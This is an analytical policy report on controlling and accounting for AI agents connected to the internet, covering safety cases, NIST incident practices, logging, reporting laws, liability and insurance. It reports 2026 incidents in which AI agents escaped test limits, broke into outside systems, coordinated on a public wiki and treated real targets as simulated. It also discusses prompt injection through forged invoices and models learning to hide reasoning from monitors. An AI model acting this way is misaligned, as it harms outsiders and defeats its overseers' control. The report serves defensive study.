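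To set a capability threshold, a developer picks a severe danger and defines the level of ability at which a model would pose it. The developer then tests for that level and adds safeguards once a model reaches it. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies two levels to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so it needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* itself applies this requirement whether or not the company plans to deploy the model. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the decision.

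OpenAI's 2025 framework covers training only at the Critical level. OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, nearly four weeks after its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. The abilities to work autonomously for long periods and to undermine safeguards mattered a great deal in July, but OpenAI had listed them as areas for further research rather than tracking them against the framework's two levels.

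A threshold also measures what a model can do, not what it is connected to. OpenAI's 2025 announcement sets no condition on internet access during training or testing. The ExploitGym tests had network limits, and the Claude exercises were supposed to, but these limits were chosen for particular tests. If a simple rule had required someone to check the connection before the first run, they would have found that the Claude exercises were online.

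OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry. Companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross one. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and does not specify how anyone would enforce them. The invoice agent's model would have the same perplexity whether it had a calculator or a key to a bank account, so thresholds for connected agents would also have to rely heavily on other tests.

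### What the companies changed after July

OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also halted work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, and it assessed each workload before letting it resume. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which seems wise given what the agents had done with the package store.

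OpenAI staff should now also pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the staff on call reviewed an alert and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. However, OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could continue for an hour. An agent that pays an invoice every two minutes would make 30 payments in that time. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

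In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, and that OpenAI can now centrally stop any research task within 35 seconds. By 18 November, OpenAI had adopted the cutoff as its general position, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls training without live internet access the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

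In October, Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations, Search Engine Journal reports. That should prevent most repeats of the cases in which Claude submitted real forms during a test. But the restriction does not cover ordinary internal work, and in one of the October cases Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with such work.

### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI's most ambitious proposed change is to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It argues for this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls a "north star". The company admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied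 safety cases to the decision to develop a system, which includes training and fine-tuning, as well as to the decision to deploy it.

If a developer is training a model by trial and error to pay invoices, the central claim of the safety case might be that no training run can send a payment order to a real bank. As evidence, the developer could show that the harness holds no real bank key and that testers inside the environment failed to reach the bank.

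Someone outside the training team then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. In this example, the dissenter might ask which other services the model can reach, and whether any of them is online. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines by 卜, describes the rest of the procedure. The training team has to answer the report, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If somebody discovers a weakness that might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

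Some of the guidelines deal with what the model learns. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out, which would give monitors less information.

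The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Read narrowly, they also exclude evaluations, so they would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during one. In practice, OpenAI now appears to cover evaluations too. According to The Insider, any research task in which a model acts as an agent, including a test, now needs an approved safety case.

A bigger weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations that study or evaluate AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not for findings to be removed merely because they are unfavourable.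 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they do not get the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough even if fully implemented, but considers full implementation a vast improvement on current practice. Both judgments seem fair. A veto before a run is more useful than an investigation afterwards, but OpenAI can rewrite the procedure whenever it likes, and competitors don't have to adopt one.

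### The ten Key Practices

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 sets the same voluntary expectations for every developer. It grew out of a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026. NSA and CISA had already joined allied governments in publishing *Careful adoption* that spring, as Edwards (2026) reported in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*. The October guidance is new in its attention to training and evaluation, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is too generous in calling it the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents.

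Everything in the document depends on its definition of a control incident, which requires a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits. These limits can be "explicit or implicit", which matters for cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police that no written rule prohibited but nobody would have wanted. The incident need not affect an outsider. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets an information system, a control incident originates with the AI system, and the harm may have nothing to do with computer security.

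A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The failed attempt in May to get online through OpenAI's package store is an example.

The practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Least privilege; clear instructions on scope; a strict network allowlist where possible; a fast way to stop agents; drills; outside auditors; a risk assessment before runs start |
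| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checks on the monitors | Monitoring of the model, harness, host machine and network; traps that reveal an agent outside its bounds; monitors and logs that agents cannot touch |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserved models, logs and rejected tool calls; key facts verified by people; a pause for similar agents; cancelled credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment before a restart | Repairs, and proof that the controls work |
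| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notice to everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target; reports that the law requires; voluntary reports on near misses |

The first stage assumes that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. That is the right assumption after 2026, but a demanding one, because controls have to work even when an agent looks for ways around them. Some evidence supports the advice on clear instructions. In AISI's simulation, adding one sentence about scope prevented most of Astra's unrequested actions against outsiders.

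Before agents restart after an incident, the operator should:

- rebuild the model, harness and tools from versions known to be sound
- fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and the means of shutdown all work
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- record the decision and the remaining risk

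Senior leadership must also be satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For instance, penalising the agent whenever a monitor catches it might make it better at avoiding the monitor.

OpenAI's experience in July shows that these conditions are useful but limited. Its agents got out again the day after it resumed tests with a repaired package store. Replaying the earlier incident might have shown only that the old route was closed. Checking all the network limits would have had a better chance of finding the next route, but the Key Practices do not specify how thorough that check must be.

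### How strong are the objections?

The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark because contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits will use their definitions. This is plausible, although the article comes from a law firm whose clients would need advice on that. Precise requirements are the easiest to adopt this way, and several of these are loose. For example, operators should use an allowlist "where possible", and leaders decide for themselves whether they are satisfied. The document also leaves severity scores for incidents to future work, so two companies may disagree about whether an action was "significant".

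TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raises two more specific objections, one of which concerns prompt injection. Under the definition, an agent that follows an attacker's hidden text has received an instruction, so the attack does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A payment to a stranger is therefore an ordinary cybersecurity matter if text in a forged invoice causes the invoice agent to make it, but may be a control incident if the agent makes it on its own initiative.

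The distinction is reasonable because an operator who finds hidden text will look for the attacker and how they got in, while one who finds none has to ask what the model learned in training. But nobody knows the cause when the payment is first discovered, and the supplier has lost money either way. A company that waits to learn the cause before preserving its logs might lose the evidence it needs to establish it. The distinction is also less clear when agents influence one another. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack through a shared message board, and the definition does not make clear whether a message from another agent could count as an instruction from an "adversarial source".

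NIST may fill part of this gap in its general incident guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering two additions to that guidance, one on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

TechRadar's other objection is that the document addresses laboratories and not the organisations their agents reach. The article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October. It puts the likely total at over 80, by the writer's own tally, and estimates that about half reached an outsider. The objection is partly unfair, because the Key Practices do recommend giving outsiders a channel to report incidents and promptly sharing timelines and transcripts with those affected. But these measures depend on the laboratory,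 and they do not help a website's owner recognise an agent or keep useful records of its visit.

The article also notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but not identity, meaning the accounts and keys through which a deployed agent acts. This omission is serious for the invoice agent, because the bank's record of orders under the agent's key is evidence that the agent cannot alter. The point holds even though Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring.

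Another gap comes from the practices' intended audience, which is primarily organisations that give highly capable agents long tasks with little supervision. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and was doing short tasks on web pages. Anthropic clearly belongs to that audience, but a small firm that tests a cheap agent on live websites could reasonably conclude that the document does not apply to it.

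### Realistic tests and sealed ones

Cutting tests off from the internet protects outsiders but limits what testers can learn. AISI's live tests in July showed how agents treated real strangers who might be useful to them, and the tests exposed some of those strangers to malicious files. In a later simulation, the institute provoked attacks hundreds of times, which would have been indefensible on the open internet. But nobody can be sure how far Astra believed the people it was attacking were real.

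In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (2023), Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues proposed testing agents on the open internet while a second model reviewed their actions. This monitor would stop a test if an action looked unsafe and log suspicious behaviour for people to examine. They tried it on AutoGPT, an early agent that often got stuck on its own. The design suits an agent that makes clumsy mistakes one at a time. It is less reassuring for hundreds of cooperating agents, or for a model whose reasoning has convinced both itself and the monitor that the network is simulated, as would have happened with Mythos 5. Speed is also a problem, since the malicious package that Mythos 5 published did its damage within about an hour.

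A stored copy of the web is a reasonable compromise for many tasks. The invoice agent could look up suppliers on saved pages and send its orders to an imitation of the bank, and no form it filled in would reach anyone. Testers would lose current information and the unpredictable replies of real people. An agent might also exploit the service that holds the copy, which is why OpenAI's guidelines call for attacks on everything a model can access during training, including an internet cache.

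Sealed training, in which a model encounters only imitation banks and strangers, may also lead it to treat real ones as imitations. Anthropic's investigation found that its models leaned towards this belief when it helped them finish a task. How much sealed training contributes to this is unknown, but it seems likely to contribute something.

If an agent meant to use the internet is trained and evaluated offline, it first connects to the internet when employees or customers start using it for practical work. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage and monitors all internal use that involves tools. The Key Practices also recommend a risk assessment before deployment. But each developer still decides for itself what an agent must do in a sealed environment before it gets a live connection.

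## Who must record, report and pay for an agent's harmful action?

When an agent makes an ordinary wrongful payment, the company that runs it will usually bear the loss and may not have to report the payment to any AI regulator. The company will also struggle to find out what went wrong, because several organisations each hold part of the record.

Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice company a forged bill in the name of its stationery supplier, with a new account number. The agent looks up the supplier, finds a fake website with the same number, updates the supplier list and pays 4,800 euros. Six weeks later, the real supplier asks why its own invoice is still unpaid. The company bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on another developer's model.

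### Who has which log?

| Party | What its records probably show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text sent to the model, its output, and any searches on the developer's own servers | Whether the bank made the payment |
| Software firm | Tool calls, checks and errors, if the firm hosts the harness | Searches on the developer's servers |
| Invoice company | The email, the edit to the supplier list and any approval | The agent's steps, if it runs on the firm's servers |
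| Bank | The key, time, account and amount | The invoice and the reason for the order |
| Host of the fake website | The page and the agent's visit | Everything that followed |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, describes this problem more generally. It lists fragmented logs as a barrier and cites research in which developers, hosts and providers each had only partial information. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It collects opinions and doesn't measure how often logs are missing, but the complaint is plausible. Even complete logs can be hard to combine. If the bank's clock runs two seconds behind the harness's, the combined record may show the payment before the check that allowed it.

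Logs can also expire before investigators obtain them. TechRadar points out that companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days, while OpenAI told Australia about one breach after 84 days and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. With 90-day retention, an Australian investigator would have had six days to save the oldest entries in the OpenAI case, and the oldest entries in the Google case would already have been deleted.

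Keeping everything for years would create a privacy problem, because the invoice agent's logs contain people's names and account numbers. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that privacy law or promises to customers may prevent a company from sharing such logs. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the October guidance on preserving evidence with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident. The invoice company could, for example, encrypt the account numbers and let investigators decrypt only those in a disputed payment.

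### Replaying the payment

An investigator who gives the agent the same forged invoice again may not see the same behavior, because a model can respond differently to the same input. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop named this as an obstacle to forensic work. If the invoice fools the agent one time in 20, there is about a 36% chance that 20 replays all go well, so 20 replays without an error wouldn't show that the invoice hadn't fooled the agent the first time.

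The fake website has probably disappeared, and the developer may have replaced the model. A useful replay needs the exact model version and its settings, the standing instructions, and every tool result the model received, including the text of the fake page. Anthropic could rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident because it had the transcript and the model. The invoice company can't do this without help from the software firm and the model developer.

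Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the bare model to separate its faults from those of the software around it, called the harness. If the bare model also accepts the forged account number, the weakness is probably in the model. If it flags the number as suspicious, the investigator should check the harness, perhaps for an instruction to avoid delaying payments. The model and the harness may also both have contributed.

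### Stopping the agent means cancelling its authority

Disconnecting the machine may not be enough to stop an agent, though it is the usual first step when a hacker takes over a single computer. After the company switches off its own server, a sub-agent at the payments firm could still hold a valid token, or a job the agent scheduled earlier could still be waiting to run.

ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop participants wanted containment to be based on an agent's permissions, with more attention to revoking credentials. In this case, the bank would cancel the payment key and any tokens issued from it, and the company would disable the agent's accounts in the mailbox and the accounting software. TechRadar notes that under the October guidance, a laboratory should revoke only the credentials it controls, so anyone else who granted access has to cancel it themselves.

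Somebody also has to look for what the agent left behind, which here is the fraudster's account number, still on the supplier list. If the company restarts the agent with a new key but doesn't correct the list, the next forged invoice will look like a routine bill from a known supplier.

### What NIST plans to change

More than 400 people took part in the workshop in May 2026, and NIST published its findings in November as IR 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, participants wanted records of an agent's reasoning and actions, because ordinary network and login monitoring may miss a prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour. Such records would help explain the wrongful payment, though a model's stated reasoning can be wrong.

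They also asked for common formats for incident reports. Rao and colleagues found the same demand a year earlier. One participant in their workshops did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Rao and colleagues also cite a finding that each public incident database uses its own criteria.

The participants also identified a gap in contracts between vendors, where they wanted audit rights, duties to notify customers and commitments to supply evidence. For the invoice company, a useful clause would require the software firm to keep tool-call logs for a year, hand them over within five days of a dispute, and warn all its customers when one of them pays a forged invoice. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, which is one argument for putting its requirements in a standard.

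NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is over twenty years old, and its third revision appeared in 2025. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes that revision as guidance for cybersecurity incidents at any organisation. NIST is considering two additions, Part A on cybersecurity incidents and Part B on misuse and malfunction. The wrongful payment might fall under both, because a fraudster deceived the agent and the agent changed a list that it should not have controlled.

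Part B may be of limited use for a case this small. NIST's workshop slides describe work on misuse and malfunction that focuses on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". MeriTalk reports that NIST may also revise SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover the life of a model, the origin of its data and forensic evidence. A new task group would discuss how to monitor and contain agents. The road map sets no deadlines for any of this work.

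### Who must receive a report?

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety knowledge from formal notice to a designated authority. The laws below mostly concern formal notice.

| Law | Who reports, and what triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Notice to affected outsiders |
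|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, after death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk, after a serious incident | Without undue delay; the voluntary Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not required | Not required |
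| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, after a "critical safety incident", mainly one with injury, death or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer, after incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Much as in California | Not required |
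| EU's NIS2 Directive | Essential or important organisation, after a significant cyber incident, including one that could cause severe disruption or loss | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report after a month | National authority or response team | Voluntary | Customers, where appropriate |
| US stock-market rules | Listed company, after a material cyber incident | Four business days after judging it material | Public filing | Not required | Only through the filing |

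(A further US law, CIRCIA, provides for reports to CISA within 72 hours from operators of critical infrastructure.)

None of the AI laws in the table clearly covers the 4,800-euro payment. The invoice company did not develop the model, and its agent probably isn't high-risk. Ordinary cyber law might apply if the company belongs to a regulated sector, but the loss is probably too small. The company can still tell its bank and the police, and it has good reason to call the bank the same day because some of the money may still be in the fraudster's account.

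The procedure for reporting serious incidents is unfinished, even for high-risk agents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered providers a form to use under Article 73. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft after the Omnibus. The reporting duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027, when the main high-risk rules now start.

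Critics also think the draft suits simple failures better than agents. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system and one event. Their example is the German fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. They want the guidance to recognise harm from interactions between systems. This would help if the invoice agent, a supplier's agent and a bank's fraud filter each made a defensible decision and the money still went to the wrong place. The guidance would also need a rule for which provider should report such a case, because that would be less clear.

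### One intrusion, no proven damage

Suppose the agent needs a supplier's account number and finds a password for the supplier's customer portal on a public web page. It logs in, reads one page and changes nothing, so nobody can show any damage.

The invoice company would have no duty under the AI laws, for the same reasons as before. The supplier might have to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours if the portal held personal data, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the supplier would first have to notice the intrusion, and a login with a valid password is easy to miss.

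Suppose an agent does the same thing while a frontier developer is training it. California's law would probably not require a report, because nobody was hurt and an incident involving one page of a supplier portal is far from a catastrophe. It could require one if the agent had deceived its developer to do this and the deception materially raised catastrophic risk. The same is probably true of New York's law.

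In the EU, whether an intrusion must be reported depends on how serious it was. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but a single page view may not count as one. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is clearer, because it recommends that the developer notify the supplier whose system the agent entered. Deployers such as the invoice company can also use the guidance.

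The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the European Commission on their July incidents before announcing them. But OpenAI filed no formal report for a later incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The headline presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but the article acknowledges that the EU AI Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

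OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes an investigation by four outside researchers, who attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Between 11 May and 2 July, the agents used the wiki as a message board, and some tried to exploit flaws in the site. The Commission would not say when it received the report. A rule triggered by a single harmful event might not cover a case like this, because almost any one edit would look trivial.

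The owner of such a site can't easily start the process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents. Insiders can use an anonymous channel and firms that build on a model have a separate one, but a wiki owner with no professional connection to the developer can use neither. California's law, by contrast, provides for reports from members of the public.

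### Who bears the loss?

The invoice company still owes the stationery supplier, because paying a fraudster does not normally settle a debt to someone else. It loses 4,800 euros unless it can recover the money from the fraudster, the bank, the software firm, the model developer or an insurer.

EU payment law requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But the company gave the agent the key, so the bank will probably argue that the company authorised the order. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account before a euro transfer, and warn the payer if it doesn't. The company may have a better claim if the bank skipped a required name check. That claim is much weaker if the harness sent the payment despite a warning, or if the company had opted out of the check for batches of payments.

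To recover money from the software firm, the company would have to show that the firm broke the contract or was careless, and that this led to the payment. Letting an agent edit its own list of approved payees is decent evidence of careless design, but the firm might answer that the company chose that setting. The contract may also cap damages, for instance at the annual fee, so a customer who pays 3,000 euros a year could win and still be 1,800 euros short. A claim against the model developer would be harder, because the developer may have no contract with the company and can say that the harness should have blocked the payment.

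The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a component can also be liable, and the model might count as a component. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. But only individuals can claim, and the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. A person whose family photos an agent deleted might be able to claim, but the invoice company could not. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

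When an outsider suffers the harm, the operator is the obvious party to sue. Trout and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The ruling suggests that blaming the software is a poor defence, but it concerned a false statement to a customer. Liability is less clear when an agent breaks into a computer system. Computer-crime laws usually require intent, which would be difficult to prove if the operator neither requested nor expected the break-in. A civil negligence claim would be more promising if the operator had ignored warnings.

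The EU inquiries of 2026 won't settle who must compensate people harmed by an agent. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers. Fines for model developers can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a fine would not compensate the owner of a damaged website. In the US, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill for a five-member board that would investigate major cyber and AI incidents but have no regulatory role, ExecutiveGov reports. Its findings could give an injured party better evidence than the developer's own account.

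Fear of lawsuits can make the account of an incident worse. National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction so that some documents stay confidential. This is sensible for a company that expects a claim, but Trout and colleagues warn that it hides findings that would help others avoid the same accident. They report evidence that this has happened in cyber insurance.

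### Why some insurers exclude AI

The company may hold a cyber or liability policy that doesn't mention AI but still covers some of its risks. Insurers call this silent cover. They dislike it because they have collected no premium for the risk and can't tell how much of it they carry. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover accounts for over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents, though Trout's employer sells AI insurance.

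Since January 2026, standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office, a US body unrelated to ISO, have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. The standard clause applies to systems that can "create content or responses", whether they draft newsletters or send money. An insurer could argue that the invoice agent's payment order was such a response.

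Insurers also worry about many customers losing money at once. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing 50,000 euros. The expected total is 50,000 euros a year whether or not the losses are linked. If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay for none, one or two of them. If all 100 companies' agents share a flaw in the same model, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying five million euros in one year. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, so a shared flaw is a realistic concern.

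An insurer could exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. To apply that exclusion to a wrongful payment, it has to show that the model caused the payment and the harness didn't, which is hard without the tool-call logs and a usable replay. If the exclusion is vague, the insurer and the policyholder would argue about what it covers when a claim is made instead of when the policy is sold.

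An insurance payout can depend as much on the number of losses as on their cause. Suppose the agent makes ten payments of 4,900 euros to the fraudster, and the policy makes the company bear the first 5,000 euros of every loss. The insurer pays nothing if the payments count as ten losses, but 44,000 euros if they count as one loss of 49,000 euros. Trout and colleagues want policies to specify what connects repeated errors, because the usual tests of time and place work poorly for software.

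Insurers say they lack data on how often agents fail, why they fail, and how much the failures cost. Developers and operators have detailed records of their own failures, while public databases cover more companies in much less detail. Many lawsuits end in private settlements. Agents can also fail without any visible error, as happened for six weeks before the stationery supplier complained. Claims data may take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then customers could be using a different model.

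Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of incidents and near misses, with anonymous voluntary reports and compulsory disclosure of severe cases. They doubt that developers will volunteer embarrassing near misses and concede that insurers have been reluctant to share data that might give them a pricing advantage. The EU's compulsory reports may not help much either, because much of the information will stay with regulators.

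Trout and colleagues propose letting insurers set prices using repeated technical tests until better data exists. This would suit their company's own standard, AIUC-1, which includes quarterly tests. Some insurers already sell AI-specific policies with limits of up to $50 million, but these are expensive and their coverage is often narrow. A buyer with an invoice agent would need to check whether a policy covers payments the agent was technically allowed to make.

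## What would a standard for connected agents have to contain, and who could check it?

Most of what a standard for connected agents would need already exists as advice. To turn that advice into a standard, somebody has to decide what an assessor examines, what counts as a pass, and which changes make the result out of date. Official programmes on agents have produced useful material, but much of their work so far has been collecting opinions and agreeing on terms.

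### Who is drafting what

In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked industry and researchers how to secure AI agents. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents saw several roles for government, including providing guidance on implementation and promoting standards.

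The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a think tank's analysis of the same replies, lists among the most common requests NIST's existing frameworks adapted for agents, narrow credentials for each agent, and a "deterministic" layer of software that enforces the rules the same way every time. Google wanted benchmarks made for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft said that existing US definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an agent causes harm using access it was given.

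According to Princeton's reply, critical infrastructure needs between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. At 100 invoices a day, the lower figure would allow the invoice agent one mistake every ten working days, and the higher figure one every 1,000. A standard that required only "high reliability" would let the company choose any error rate within that hundredfold range.

NIST has since dealt with parts of this. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes ten tenets from October. Under them, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and gets only minimal, temporary access. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current technology and standards can't fully meet all ten. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them,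 open for comment until 18 December. The catalogue is meant to give other standards a common language.

Singapore announced its framework earlier, on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first in the world to guide companies comprehensively on deploying agents responsibly. IMDA, the government authority that wrote the framework, recommends defining points at which a person must approve the agent's work, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of whether that oversight still works, because people come to trust a machine that is usually right. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework applies to agents that a company buys as well as those it builds. It is voluntary, but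 companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The international bodies are further from a result. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on benchmarks and adversarial testing for generative AI, which ISO/IEC's AI committee considered in April. The standard would make test results easier to reproduce and compare, but IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* notes that such standards usually take several years of review and voting. It also covers generative AI in general rather than agents specifically. The ITU launched a group on trust and identity for people and agents in July. IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026) lists the group's planned outputs, including definitions, ways to assess an agent throughout its life, and security benchmarks for continuous assessment. The group scheduled its first meeting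 for November 2026 and its second for January.

| Body | Available now | Planned or in draft |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Summary of replies on agent security; ten identity tenets; voluntary practices for training and testing | Catalogue of attacks; practice guide on identity; incident guidance |
| Singapore's IMDA | Voluntary framework for companies that deploy agents | International testing standard, through ISO/IEC |
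| ISO/IEC | General AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42119-8 on testing generative AI |
| CEN-CENELEC | No separate standard for agents | General AI Act standards that take some account of autonomy and tools |
| ETSI | EN 304 223, on the security of AI systems in general | Product standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, with agent functions left out of the one for browsers |
| ITU | No agreed terms for agents yet | Common terms for telecoms networks in 2027; output of the new group |

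### Seven requirements

The proposals overlap enough to suggest seven core requirements. The last column lists the evidence an assessor could reasonably ask the invoice company to produce.

| Requirement | Who proposes it or something close | Evidence of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| A defined unit of assessment | Liu, who treats the harness as something to govern along with the model | Version numbers for the model, harness, tools, permissions and instructions, matching those in live use |
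| An inventory of external actions and affected parties | Nannini and colleagues | A list of tools, accounts and outside systems that agrees with network and bank records |
| Grades for actions, by harm and reversibility | IMDA | A grade and a reason for each action, and a record of the approvals that the grade requires |
| Limits enforced outside the model | Many replies to NIST; *Careful adoption* | Forbidden tool calls sent straight to the harness, all refused |
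| A tested stop | NIST, NSA and CISA | A timed drill that includes sub-agents and scheduled jobs |
| Reassessment after changes | Nannini and colleagues; AIUC-1, through quarterly tests | A complete log of changes, each with a test result or a reason for not testing |
| Notice to third parties | NIST, NSA and CISA | A working contact address, and a drill that measures the time until an outsider hears |

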